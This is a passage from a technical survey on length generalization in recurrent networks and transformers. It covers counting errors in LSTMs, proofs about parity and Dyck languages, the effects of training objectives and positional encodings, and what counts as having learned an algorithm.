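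However, the score of 0% makes the failure look more complete than it was. A string counts as wrong if the network makes even one mistake, and the first mistake came on average at position 917 of 1,000. Even if every later prediction was wrong, the networks got about 92% of the symbols right, enough to pass a 90% threshold for token accuracy. The networks still might not handle every string of 917 symbols. In Dyck-1 the right answer depends only on whether the count is zero, so an inaccurate count causes no mistake until the brackets are nearly balanced.

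### How small errors end a count

An LSTM has no integers inside it. Its memory cell holds a real number c, which changes at each step according to

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t,$$

where f is the gate that keeps the old value, i is the gate that lets in new information, and c̃ is the proposed change. To count exactly, the cell needs both gates at 1 and a change of +1 or −1. In exact mathematics the gate function only approaches 1, but computers round. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an input above about 17 makes the gate exactly 1, so a perfect counter is possible. Training seldom pushes the gates that far: El-Naggar and colleagues found such saturated values in only a few of their networks.

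Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that goes up by 0.99 for each a and down by 0.98 for each b. After n of each, it holds 0.01n instead of zero. Suppose the network accepts when the value is within half a step, 0.49, of zero. Its counting then fails in stages:

1. Up to n = 49, the leftover is at most 0.49 and the network accepts a^n b^n.
2. From n = 50, the leftover is too large, so it rejects the correct string. One more b brings the value back near zero, so it accepts a^n b^(n+1).
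3. From n = 148, it needs two extra b's, and the error keeps growing.

The real LSTM followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Beyond n = 256, it rejected a^n b^n and accepted a^n b^(n+1) instead, until the deviation grew further. If its cutoff was also half a step, its cell drifted by only about one five-hundredth of a step per pair of symbols.

In general, a drift of ε steps per pair makes the count wrong once n reaches about 1/(2ε). Passing at every n up to N therefore shows only that a network's drift is below about 1/(2N). Raising N from 100 to 1,000 lowers that limit tenfold, but the limit stays above zero for any N.

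Some of the networks that Gers and colleagues examined relied on unequal steps to detect the end of a run. They counted up in slightly smaller steps than they counted down, so that the cell fell below zero only at the last b. With steps u up and d down, this works if the value is still positive one b earlier, which requires

$$nu - (n-1)d > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad n < \frac{d}{d-u}.$$

If the network that reached n = 10,000 worked this way, its two steps differed by less than one part in 10,000, but it would still fail at some larger n.

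A gate f slightly below 1 causes a different error, because the cell loses a fixed share of its value at every step. Suppose f is 0.999 and each bracket changes the cell by 1. Ten opening brackets followed by ten closing ones leave the cell at −0.1, close enough to zero. Five hundred opening brackets bring it to only 394, and it returns to zero after 332 closing brackets, 168 too early. The cell loses more per step when the count is high, so deep nesting causes a larger error than shallow nesting. Small errors also add up, so reading the ten-and-ten pattern six times in a row produces an error above 0.5 even though the nesting never gets deeper.

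Lan and colleagues point out that networks fail at counts in the low hundreds, while even 16-bit numbers can hold much larger values, so the number format does not explain the failures. The design of the cell can be a cause. A GRU keeps each entry of its state between −1 and 1, so if one entry had to represent every count from 0 to 1,000, neighboring counts would be only 0.002 apart on average. A small error would then be enough to turn one count into the next.

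### Measuring the error as well as the score

If accumulated error causes late failures, researchers can look for it before accuracy drops. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) do this in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* for tasks with a fixed number of states: parity, a running sum modulo 6, and the order of three objects after repeated rearrangement. They trained recurrent models on sequences of up to 60 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 1,000, with a pass mark of 90%.

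They distinguish networks by whether they can correct an error in their own state. In Mamba and many other fast recurrent models, the update for a given input is affine: it multiplies the old state by a matrix and adds a constant. Consider an input sequence that should leave every state unchanged, such as two 1s in parity. Let c_g be the hidden vector that stands for state g. An exact affine tracker must map each of these vectors to itself, so for any two states g and g′,

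$$A c_g + b = c_g \quad\text{and}\quad A c_{g'} + b = c_{g'}, \quad\text{hence}\quad A(c_g - c_{g'}) = c_g - c_{g'}.$$

The matrix therefore does not change the directions that separate the states or any error in those directions, so errors accumulate. A nonlinear update, such as one with tanh, can instead pull a slightly wrong vector back toward the nearest correct one, much as rounding does.

A perfectly saturated LSTM counter has no such correction either. An opening bracket raises the cell by 1 and a closing bracket lowers it by 1, so an error of 0.1 remains 0.1. The counter is reliable only because its updates add no new error. Chung and colleagues' proof covers a finite number of states, so it doesn't directly settle what is possible for counters without an upper limit.

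Besides accuracy, the researchers measured how networks recover from a disturbance. They added random noise to the hidden state at step 20 and compared the result with an undisturbed run on the same input. Tanh networks reduced the error by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. The error also shrank in the Mamba models, but through decay of the whole state rather than selective correction. In a network whose gates depended only on the input, the error grew.

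Their other measure is the ratio

$$q(t) = \frac{R(t)}{M(t)},$$

where R is the average distance between the network's readings for a state and the center of those readings, and M is the smallest distance between two such centers. When q is below one half, a typical reading is still closer to its own center than to any other. On the three-object task, the step at which q first crossed one half predicted the greatest length at which a model still passed, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. Accuracy usually gave out later, when q was close to 1, so the ratio can warn of a failure that a test of accuracy has not yet reached.

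The results also show that passing a task on long strings does not prove that a network corrects errors. The tanh networks passed all three tasks at length 1,000, but the network with input-dependent gates, which amplified errors, also passed the three-object task up to length 500 with one layer and 1,000 with two. Parity is an especially weak test of error correction. In an affine network, each 1 can swap the vectors for *even* and *odd* and reverse the sign of any error. The error never disappears, but the answer stays right as long as the error is smaller than the margin between the two states. A one-layer Mamba variant that allows negative gates passed parity at length 1,000 but reached only 100 on the other two tasks.

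Chung and colleagues report the best model from a search over settings and three random seeds, so these lengths are best-run figures.

### How far a test should go

Other recent experiments confirm that a longer test can change the ranking of architectures as well as their scores. In *On Subquadratic Architectures*, Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) trained several alternatives to the transformer at length 128 and tested them at 4 and 16 times that length. The table shows accuracy in percent. It includes xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, with and without its nonlinear recurrent layers. It also includes a version of Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent design, that permits negative factors in its state update.

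| Network | a^n b^n: 512 | 2,048 | Parity: 512 | 2,048 | Three objects: 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM, with recurrent layers | 94.3 | 83.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| xLSTM, without them | 96.3 | 89.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative factors | 99.3 | 98.3 | 100 | 47.2 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 85.2 | 24.1 | 8.7 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 0.9 |

At length 512, Gated DeltaNet and the xLSTM with recurrent layers both score 100% on parity and the three-object task. At 2,048, only the xLSTM still does. The parity scores can't be plain accuracy on yes-or-no answers, since guessing would then score about 50%. Some of the researchers helped to develop xLSTM and present it as the strongest design overall, but Gated DeltaNet does better on a^n b^n at both lengths. On a^n b^n c^n, however, Gated DeltaNet falls to 23.3% at length 2,048.

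*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a much earlier limit. The networks tracked five colored balls through a series of swaps, after training on 2 to 10 swaps. A small transformer that applied the same layer once per swap got the whole arrangement right in 90.6% of tests with 11 to 19 swaps, but in only 4.6% with 20 to 40. A larger version scored 99.4% and 35.1%. With 40 to 80 swaps, even the best networks were near chance. Tests that stopped at 19 swaps would therefore have suggested that both networks generalize, and tests that started at 40 would have shown no difference between them.

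In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) got much further on a similar task with five items in five boxes. They modified a small pretrained language model to run its middle layers once for each move, and trained each pass to give the arrangement after that many moves. They also rescaled the internal state after every pass to stop its size from drifting. Trained on at most 32 moves, the model got the full arrangement right in 95.5% of tests with 512 moves, 16 times the training length. The same base model scored 0.8% when it wrote out every step as text, the rate expected from guessing among the 120 possible arrangements.

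The rescaling was essential. In a related task with at most 16 moves in training, accuracy with rescaling stayed above the midpoint between chance and 100% up to 16 times the training length, the longest test, but without rescaling it fell below that midpoint before 2.2 times the training length. This fits the view that uncontrolled changes in the state limit how far a network generalizes, although training on intermediate arrangements was also necessary.

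No fixed multiple of the training length is enough for every network. Twice the training length was too short a test for LSTMs on Dyck-1, while the Kalman-filter network still passed at a thousand times its largest training n. It is better to test until the network fails and report where that happens. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018) proposes testing a language's strings in order of length until the network has made a set number of mistakes. It also repeats the test after every pass through the training data, which shows whether the limit is stable or only briefly high. If the network has not failed when the test ends, the result is only a lower bound on its limit.

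Measuring loss on shorter strings can't yet replace testing on long ones. El-Naggar and colleagues examined 60 LSTM snapshots from different stages of training and found that those with lower loss on strings of 52 to 100 symbols tended to make their first mistake later in strings of 1,000. The loss explained 59% of the variation in where the first mistake occurred for LSTMs, but only 20% for simpler recurrent networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

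### Length, depth and the largest count

In a^n b^n, n determines the whole string, so a longer string always reaches a higher count. *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars* (2018) notes that a^n b^n may be considered the simplest context-free language. In Dyck-1, length and count can vary separately. A string of 1,000 symbols might repeat `()` 500 times, so that the count never exceeds 1, or it might open 500 brackets before closing any. A network could handle the repeated pairs with two states and no counter.

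To separate the effects of length and depth, El-Naggar and colleagues built strings that were all 2,000 symbols long and repeated j opening brackets followed by j closing ones. The depth, j, ranged from 10 to 1,000. LSTMs and GRUs did better when j was small. With j = 500, the count should first return to zero at position 1,000. The LSTMs mostly failed shortly before that point, as one would expect if their count fell too fast. The GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began. Most of the ReLU networks failed exactly at position 1,000, because their count had fallen by less than it had risen and was still above zero.

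Whether length or depth is more revealing to test therefore depends on how the network counts. A ReLU counter adds and subtracts fixed amounts, so its error depends on how many brackets of each kind it has read, not on their order. A leaky LSTM cell also loses more when the count is high. An experimenter who doesn't know which mechanism the network uses needs to vary length at a fixed depth and depth at a fixed length. In the test with repeated blocks, j = 10, 20 and 25 stay within the greatest depth possible in a training string of 50 symbols, while the whole string is 40 times longer. Larger values of j exceed the training range in both length and depth.

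*RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) studies bracket languages with a cap on nesting depth, using networks whose numerical precision doesn't grow with input length. A network that has learned such a language could be right on strings of any length within the cap and still fail on the first string one level too deep. If the test strings rarely exceed the cap, making them longer will hardly help to detect it.

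The composition of the test strings matters for the same reason. There are about 2 × 10^27 balanced strings of 100 symbols with one kind of bracket, so a test of 5,000 covers only the shapes its generator tends to produce. In the parity task, a string of 1,000 symbols with only ten 1s requires ten changes of state, far fewer than a typical random string of 100 symbols.

The way a task is written can matter more than its length. In Jung and colleagues' swap task, the small looped transformer scored 90.6% on 11 to 19 swaps when each swap was a single symbol and the input had no positional encoding. It scored 18.0% with standard positional encoding, and 0.3% when each swap was also spelled out in several words. Both of these versions had scored 100% within the training range. All three versions used the same rule and number of swaps, so the number of updates alone can't explain the lower scores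 on longer sequences.

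## What failure shows

A low score can mean that no setting of the weights computes the rule. It can also mean that suitable weights exist but training does not find them, that the training data favor a different rule, or that the network's input encoding fails on long strings. Each explanation requires different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
| No weights compute the rule | a proof that covers the architecture as tested |
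| Training misses the right weights | low accuracy on the training strings, although someone has built a working network of the same design by hand |
| The data favor another rule | high accuracy on the training strings, with errors on new ones that follow a simpler rule |
| The encoding breaks on long strings | a change to the encoding alone restores the score |

Accuracy on the training strings is the easiest thing to check, and a network that has not learned those strings gives no evidence about how it generalizes. More than one explanation for a failure can also be true at once, since an encoding may fail on long strings only because the training data included none.

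### What an LSTM can count

Proofs about what a network can compute depend on their assumptions. In the 1990s Siegelmann and Sontag proved that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, given infinitely precise numbers and unlimited computing time. Their network stores a stack in one number g, and pushes a zero onto the stack by replacing g with g/4 + 1/4. Weiss and colleagues point out that a 32-bit number can hold only about 15 such zeros.

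They therefore assumed finite precision and one step of computation per input symbol, which is how people use these networks in practice. Under these assumptions, an LSTM can still act as a finite automaton with several counters. Each counter is one entry of the memory cell, and it counts when its input and forget gates are both at 1. Closing only the input gate keeps the count unchanged, and closing both gates resets it to zero. The network reads the counter through tanh(c), which is 0 when the count is zero and at least 0.76 in absolute value at every other integer, so the network can easily test for zero.

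A GRU has no such setting, because a single gate z controls both what it keeps and what it adds:

$$h_t = z_t\,h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\,\tilde{h}_t.$$

A GRU must shrink the old value of an entry in its hidden state to add anything to it. Weiss and colleagues conclude that neither GRUs nor simple recurrent networks with tanh can count without limit in a single entry. They argue less formally that a network trained to count using several entries could not generalize to counts absent from its training data.

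The LSTM's counter would stop rising at about 16.8 million in 32-bit arithmetic, because adding 1 no longer changes the stored number. Trained LSTMs fail on a^n b^n at much smaller counts, so a lack of expressivity can't explain their failures.

### Whether a transformer can compute parity

The best-known negative result for transformers is in Hahn (2019), *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. Its strongest theorem assumes hard attention, in which each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. For any such network, one can fix a small share of the symbols, say 10%, so that they attract nearly all the attention. The output then depends on a bounded number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is, so in a long enough string some free symbol has no influence. Flipping that symbol changes the string's parity but not the network's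 answer, so the network is wrong on one of the two strings. The same argument shows that these transformers cannot recognize the Dyck languages, even with one kind of bracket.

Real transformers use soft attention, a weighted average over all positions, and Hahn proves a weaker limit for them. If the network's operations are smooth and its weights stay fixed, changing one symbol in a string of length n changes the final activation by at most a constant divided by n. The network's probabilities for legal and illegal strings must therefore get closer as strings get longer. This limits the network's confidence, but it can still classify every string correctly, for example by giving legal strings 0.5001 and illegal ones 0.4999. Hahn notes that proving equally strong limits for soft attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

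Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, used this gap to build a two-layer transformer that recognizes parity at every length. Let k be the number of 1s. The first layer attends equally to all positions, which gives the average k/n. Each position also carries its own number divided by the length, i/n, and the network combines the two into

$$\frac{\max(0, k-i-1) - 2\max(0, k-i) + \max(0, k-i+1)}{n},$$

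which is 1/n at position i = k and zero everywhere else. The question of whether k is odd has now become the question of whether the marked position is odd. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and the other more to even ones, and the network subtracts the second result from the first. When n is even, the final score is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

for some positive constant c. It is positive exactly when k is odd, and the network accepts if it is positive.

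The margin is tiny, as Hahn's result requires. At n = 1,000, the probability for a string with an odd number of 1s is at most about 0.5000005. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and it made no mistakes. They could also make the margin large with layer normalization, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. But this works only without the small constant that all practical implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. With the constant included, the operation is smooth and Hahn's limit applies again.

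The construction is also unusual because its positional encoding, i/n, depends on the length of the whole string. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, removed these assumptions. Their four-layer transformer computes parity with soft attention, no layer normalization and positional encodings that don't depend on the length. It also works when each position attends only to earlier ones, as in language models.

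Kozachinskiy and colleagues also prove that any fixed one-layer transformer, whatever its training, must fail at parity once strings are long enough. They count how many single-symbol flips change the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity the average is n, because every flip changes the answer. For a one-layer transformer it grows only slightly faster than √n. A deeper transformer's failure needs a different explanation, at least if its positional encoding is as good as theirs.

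### When training misses the solution

Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings as their hand-built one. They tried many settings, but none of the transformers learned parity. To see why, they varied the one weight in their hand-built solution that computes k/n. The loss rose and fell so rapidly around the correct value that even a slight displacement would make it hard for gradient descent to return to that value.

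In that case a good solution exists but is hard to reach. A different problem arises if the training objective ranks a worse network above the correct one, because then a better search would not help. Lan, Chemla and Katzir tested for this on a^n b^n in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024). They used Weiss and colleagues' method to build an LSTM with three hidden units that gives the right probabilities for every n. They then trained networks of the same design in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights, the penalties on large weights and the rule for stopping.

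The network with the lowest validation loss was trained on n up to 21. It was correct up to n = 72, but from n = 73 it also accepted strings with one b too few. Lan and colleagues compared its loss with that of the hand-built network under several objectives. The table gives the lowest loss they found near each network. L1 and L2 are common penalties, proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and the sum of their squares, respectively. Both are multiplied by 0.1 here.

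| Objective | Hand-built | Trained, stopped early | Trained without early stopping or penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Prediction loss + L1 | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| Prediction loss + L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| Minimum description length | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

The correct network does not have the lowest prediction loss. A finite sample never matches the true probabilities exactly, so a network can always gain a little by fitting the sample's chance deviations. The usual penalties increase the correct network's disadvantage. Its gates need large weights to be fully open or closed, and Lan and colleagues used 127, which adds about 1,600 to the L2 penalty for each such weight. An input of about 17 would be enough, but even if all the weights shrank in that proportion, the L2 total would be roughly 670, still far above 42. The coefficient of 0.1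 is very large relative to a prediction loss of 0.36, but a smaller one would not reverse the order, because the two networks' prediction losses are nearly equal and the penalty determines which ranks higher.

Minimum description length, which counts the bits needed to encode both the network and the data, reverses the order. Lan and colleagues encode each weight as a fraction. In their code, 127 takes 19 bits, while a typical trained weight such as 0.731 takes 43, so a large whole number can take fewer bits than a small number with more decimal places. By a rough calculation, encoding the training strings takes about 2,800 bits with either network, so nearly all of the difference comes from the weights. Minimum description length was the only objective tested under which the correct network had the lowest loss in its neighborhood.

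The researchers looked only at two-dimensional slices around a few networks. They acknowledge that better solutions under L1 or L2 may exist outside those slices, and that a faulty network might have an even shorter description. The outcome also depends on the search method as well as the objective, as the LSTMs trained with a Kalman filter showed.

A simpler network shows more precisely what training misses. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2023) studies a linear network whose state is a single number, h. At each step, the network multiplies h by U, then adds a for an opening bracket or b for a closing one. The task is to tell whether a string has the same number of opening and closing brackets, in any order, and h should be zero if and only if the numbers are equal.

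Two-bracket strings are enough to determine the weights. After `()` the state is b + Ua and after `)(` it is a + Ub, and both must be zero. Setting them equal gives (b − a)(1 − U) = 0, so either U = 1 or a = b. If a = b, the first equation makes U = −1, and then `((` would also end at zero, which is wrong. So U must be 1 and b must be −a. El-Naggar and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for strings of every length.

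They then trained such networks on strings of 2, 4 or 8 brackets to detect whether the opening brackets outnumber the closing ones. Every network without bias terms classified all its training strings correctly. On strings of 50 brackets, their average accuracy was 69.0%, 89.3% and 92.7%, respectively. The weights came closer to the two conditions as the training strings got longer, but generally did not meet them.

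The task's labels probably contributed to the counting errors. A balanced string is labeled "not more opening brackets", but an exact counter ends at zero, which the output function turns into a probability of one half. The loss falls if closing brackets count for slightly more than opening ones, so that the state ends below zero. On average, the trained weights were off in that direction. When the researchers made "equal" a separate class, this bias disappeared, but the networks still did not count exactly. According to Lan and colleagues, El-Naggar and others also proved that for a single-layer ReLU network, the exact counting solution is not at an optimum of two common losses.

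### When the data fit more than one rule

A network can also score perfectly in training by following a rule the experimenter did not intend. In *What They Do When in Doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) trained networks on a single example, with l a's as input and l b's as output, and tested them on inputs up to ten symbols longer or shorter. A network that counts writes one b for each a, while one that has memorized the example always writes l b's. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs that followed each rule perfectly.

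| Network | l | Counting | Memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| | 30 | 97 | 0 |
| | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Transformer | 10 to 40 | 0 | over 97 |

The example fits both rules equally well, so the difference comes from the networks' inductive biases. The LSTM's bias depends on the example's length, since it counts after a long example but not after a short one. At l = 10 it follows neither rule perfectly, so perfect scores alone could not show which rule it favors. Kharitonov and Chaabouni therefore also measured how many bits it takes to transmit further examples of each rule when the network predicts them and learns from each in turn. By this measure, the LSTM leaned toward memorizing at l = 10.

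More data can rule out unintended rules, but the amount needed varies greatly between architectures. In more than 200,000 training runs, Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for the smallest number of training strings with which a network learns modular addition. A network passed if at least one of 15 runs predicted new strings of the same lengths almost perfectly. For parity, the number of training strings needed changes with their maximum length.

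| Labels | Network | 5 symbols | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Transformer | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
| | LSTM | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| Running answer after every symbol | Transformer | 27 | 313 | about 2,000 | about 11,700 |
| | LSTM | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

It is less surprising that the LSTM needed only two strings given that parity has two states and two input symbols. That leaves four transitions to learn, and a string of 20 or 30 symbols can show each of them several times. The transformer needs more data as strings get longer, even though longer strings carry more labels. It does better if it writes out the running answers after reading the whole input, because it can then read its earlier answers. In that format it needed 744 strings for lengths up to 20.

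All these tests stay within the training range. A transformer that fails at parity on strings of up to 20 symbols with final answers only has therefore failed to learn the task within the experiment's limit of 250,000 training steps, rather than failed to generalize to longer strings.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also asked whether a network reuses what it learns at one length when it handles another. They defined a sharing factor,

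$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}},$$

where N_n is the number of strings needed to learn length n alone, and N_joint is the number needed to learn all lengths up to L with one network. If κ is well above 1, examples of one length help with the others. For addition modulo 5, this was true of LSTMs when they received the final answer or a running answer after each symbol. The transformer's κ was about 1 or less in every format. When it wrote out the running answers at the end, κ was 0.28, so one network for all lengths needed more than three times as much data as separate networks for each length put together.

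The settings with a high κ were also the ones where networks generalized to longer strings. This suggests that the transformers learn a separate rule for each length, and rules for lengths 2 to 10 do not cover length 11. The evidence is indirect because it comes from counting training strings, not from examining the networks.

### When the encoding breaks

Chiang and Cholak give a clear example of an encoding problem in a task that is much easier than parity: deciding whether a string starts with a 1. Transformers learned it on short strings, but those trained at length 10 did hardly better than guessing at length 1,000. The network must attend to the first position. If that position's attention score exceeds all the others by c, its share of the attention is

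$$\frac{e^c}{e^c + n - 1}.$$

With c = 4, the first position gets 86% of the attention when n is 10 but only 5% when n is 1,000. Multiplying all attention scores by log n keeps this share from shrinking toward zero. With this change, networks trained at each length tested, including 10, reached perfect accuracy at 1,000. Since the rule and the training data stayed the same, the original failure must have come from how attention scales with length.

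A network can also fail because it has no trained encoding for later positions, such as position 51 when its training strings stop at 50. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) tried to separate this problem from counting itself. Their networks read a run of a's and must write the running count after each one, with up to 50 a's in training and 100 in testing. They start numbering positions at a random point so that every position encoding gets trained.

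Even so, all the transformers scored 0% beyond 50 on the plain task. The number words above 50 never appear as answers in training, so the networks had no reason to produce them. Adding the list of numbers from 1 to 100 to the training data didn't help, because a network can recite the list without connecting it to quantities. Chang and Bisk therefore designed variants that show the larger numbers in other ways:

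- **Helper symbol:** the network also sees runs of up to 100 b's.
- **Shifted start:** the string begins with a number, such as 30, and the count continues from there.
- **Modular:** the network writes the count modulo 10.
- **Selective:** the network keeps separate counts for ten different symbols, none of which occurs more than ten times.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of four-layer transformers on lengths 51 to 100 (up to 100 symbols in total for the selective task). Rotary encoding, which many large language models use, changes attention scores according to the distance between two positions. Scalar encoding stores each position as a single number.

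| Task | None | Sine waves | Learned | Rotary | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper symbol | 100 | 71.7 | 69.3 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Shifted start | 46.1 | 48.6 | 51.9 | 98.9 | 83.8 |
| Modular | 11.8 | 100 | 100 | 11.8 | 12.1 |
| Selective | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.5 | 98.2 |

No encoding works for every task, so a researcher who tried only one could have concluded almost anything about whether transformers count. The encodings also fail in different ways. On the modular task, networks with no encoding or rotary encoding scored about 12% even on lengths seen in training. All the input symbols are the same, and a weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector whatever the weights, so these networks could not tell one position from another. With a special symbol at the start of the string, they could do the task within the training range. The network with scalar encoding was perfect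 up to 50 and failed only beyond that.

These figures are upper limits, because Chang and Bisk report the best of five runs and the best point in each run. The rotary network that reached 98.9% failed when the test strings were four times as long as the training strings. An LSTM with one layer solved every variant at twice the training length, and a simple recurrent network nearly did. Newer recurrent designs, including Mamba, did much worse. Chang and Bisk suspect that the simplified state updates that make these designs fast to train also make them worse at counting. The LSTM's success may not extend to longer strings. On Dyck-1, LSTMs had also looked almost perfect at twice the training length, but accumulated errors eventually made them lose count.

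### Predicting which tasks extend to longer strings

If failures on long strings followed a known pattern, a benchmark could test a prediction instead of producing isolated results. For transformers, the most successful attempt to find such a pattern uses a small programming language called C-RASP. Its programs count how many positions so far satisfy some condition and compare sums of such counts. To recognize Dyck-1, for example, a program marks each position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. It accepts the string if no position is marked and the total numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. Majority needs an even simpler program, but no C-RASP program can compute parity.

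*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) connects such programs to learning. It considers a hypothetical learner that is given the right answer for every input up to length n/2. Among the transformers that reproduce these answers, the learner picks one that is nearly the simplest by a measure that includes the number of layers, the size of the weights and the amount of attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, then for all large enough n the chosen transformer is correct on every input up to length n, twice the length of the inputs it was chosen on.

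This learner is far from ordinary training. It is given every string, always finds a near-optimal network and minimizes a measure that standard training does not include. The theory also assumes that attention scores are multiplied by the logarithm of the length, as Chiang and Cholak had proposed. Huang and colleagues have not proved that transformers must fail on tasks without such a program, but their experiments matched the theory's predictions of both success and failure. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) also summarizes later work as showing that transformers without positional encodings tend to generalize to longer strings on tasks with a C-RASP program and tend to fail on tasks without one. A version of C-RASP with some access to positions plays the same role for transformers with absolute encodings.

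The theory distinguishes what transformers can compute from what they are likely to generalize to inputs longer than those in training. They can compute parity, but parity has no C-RASP program, which is consistent with their long record of failure on longer inputs. A transformer with hard attention cannot recognize Dyck-1, but the theory predicts that one with soft attention will succeed.

In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) determine exactly which regular languages have C-RASP programs and give an efficient algorithm for checking whether a given regular language has one. In one example, they compare two languages that look almost the same: strings in the first are sequences of the blocks `ab` and `bbaa`, and strings in the second are sequences of `ab` and `aabb`. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols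 and tested on strings of up to 150 generalized very differently on the two languages.

Counting explains why the first language is easier. The balance is the number of a's minus the number of b's so far. In `bbaa` it always drops to −2 before returning to zero, so whenever it is back at zero, it must have stepped from 0 to −1 as many times as from −1 to −2. A program that compares these two totals catches the first mistake. In the second language the balance may rise to 1 or to 2, so no such equality holds, and the network has to know what came just before. According to Yang and colleagues, earlier classifications of regular languages could not explain this difference in difficulty.

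The prediction concerns the limit of ever longer training strings and doesn't specify a sufficient length, so a transformer that fails on Majority after training on strings of 40 symbols would not refute the theory. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive notion so far, but reports that no algorithm can compute the required training length for all C-RASP programs. For two restricted versions of the language, the paper proves bounds that are exponentially better than earlier ones.

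Chang and Bisk's networks had to name each count, which takes a new output symbol for every number, whereas C-RASP programs compare counts over a fixed alphabet. Because of this difference, their results may appear to conflict with a theory in which counting is the basic operation but need not do so.

### From one failure to a general claim

Failure on a benchmark directly supports the claim that one training recipe, with its particular network size, objective, encoding and amount of data, did not find the rule in these runs. Even this claim needs several runs, because results can depend on the starting weights. The recipe also includes details that look minor, such as whether the labels give a running answer. That detail alone determined whether Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformer learned parity on strings of up to 30 symbols.

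A claim about an architecture needs either a proof whose assumptions match the network under test or failures across many different training recipes. Such a proof exists for one-layer transformers on parity, so no further experiments are needed. Deeper transformers have failed repeatedly, and a theory predicts these failures, so it is reasonable to expect the next standard transformer to fail on long strings too. It would not be surprising if a modified one succeeded, though, because small changes, such as allowing negative gates in Mamba or scaling attention scores by log n, have reversed such conclusions before.

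A claim that neural networks in general cannot learn a rule is much harder to support, because a single network that learns the rule refutes it. Simple recurrent networks have learned parity many times. Lan and colleagues make a more careful general claim, that networks miss exact solutions because of the objectives people train them with. They see no reason why this should not also apply to transformers, but their evidence comes from one language and one small LSTM, so the extension to other architectures is still a conjecture. Their claim is also about training objectives rather than neural networks as such, since the correct solution in their experiment was itself a neural network.

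## What it means to have learned an algorithm

When researchers write that a network has learned an algorithm, they may be making any of four claims. The table lists them from weakest to strongest. Each row's example is a way of computing parity that satisfies that row's claim but not the next one.

| Claim | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the tests | the correct answer for every tested string | look up the string in a list of tested strings |
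| Right everywhere | the correct answer for every string of any length | count the 1s, divide by two and check the remainder |
| Same distinctions | two histories lead to the same internal state exactly when they do in the target automaton | find the parity of each pair of symbols, then keep combining the results until one bit is left |
| Same procedure | the same steps in the same order | flip a bit at every 1 |

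Two programs can use different methods to check whether a string has an odd number of 1s. One flips a bit at every 1, so on `10111` it goes through *odd*, *odd*, *even*, *odd* and *even*. The other counts the 1s and divides the total, four, by two, which leaves no remainder. Both programs reject `10111`, and they give identical answers on all other strings too.

The two programs remember different things, however. The bit is the same after `1` and after `111`, but the counting program holds 1 after the first and 3 after the second. A recognizer only has to tell two histories apart if they have a distinguishing suffix, which is a continuation that makes one a legal string and the other an illegal one. The histories `1` and `11` have one, because adding a 0 gives `10`, which is legal, and `110`, which is not. But `1` and `111` have none, so the counting program separates them needlessly. Trained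 networks also make needless distinctions. Delétang and colleagues examined a simple recurrent network that had solved parity and found four clusters of states, though two would be enough. They describe the clusters as the parity so far combined with the last symbol, but they also say that the network tracks the parity of the other symbol, which would give a different set of four.

Networks that keep the same distinctions can also differ in the steps they use. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes two procedures that language models use to work out the final arrangement of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. One combines neighboring rearrangements into longer and longer groups. The other first computes whether the overall rearrangement is odd or even, then finds the rest of the answer by grouping.

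The procedure a machine uses affects which inputs it fails on. A counter that adds 1 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic stops increasing at 16,777,216, so a parity program that relied on it would classify every string with more 1s than that as even. The program that flips a bit has no such limit.

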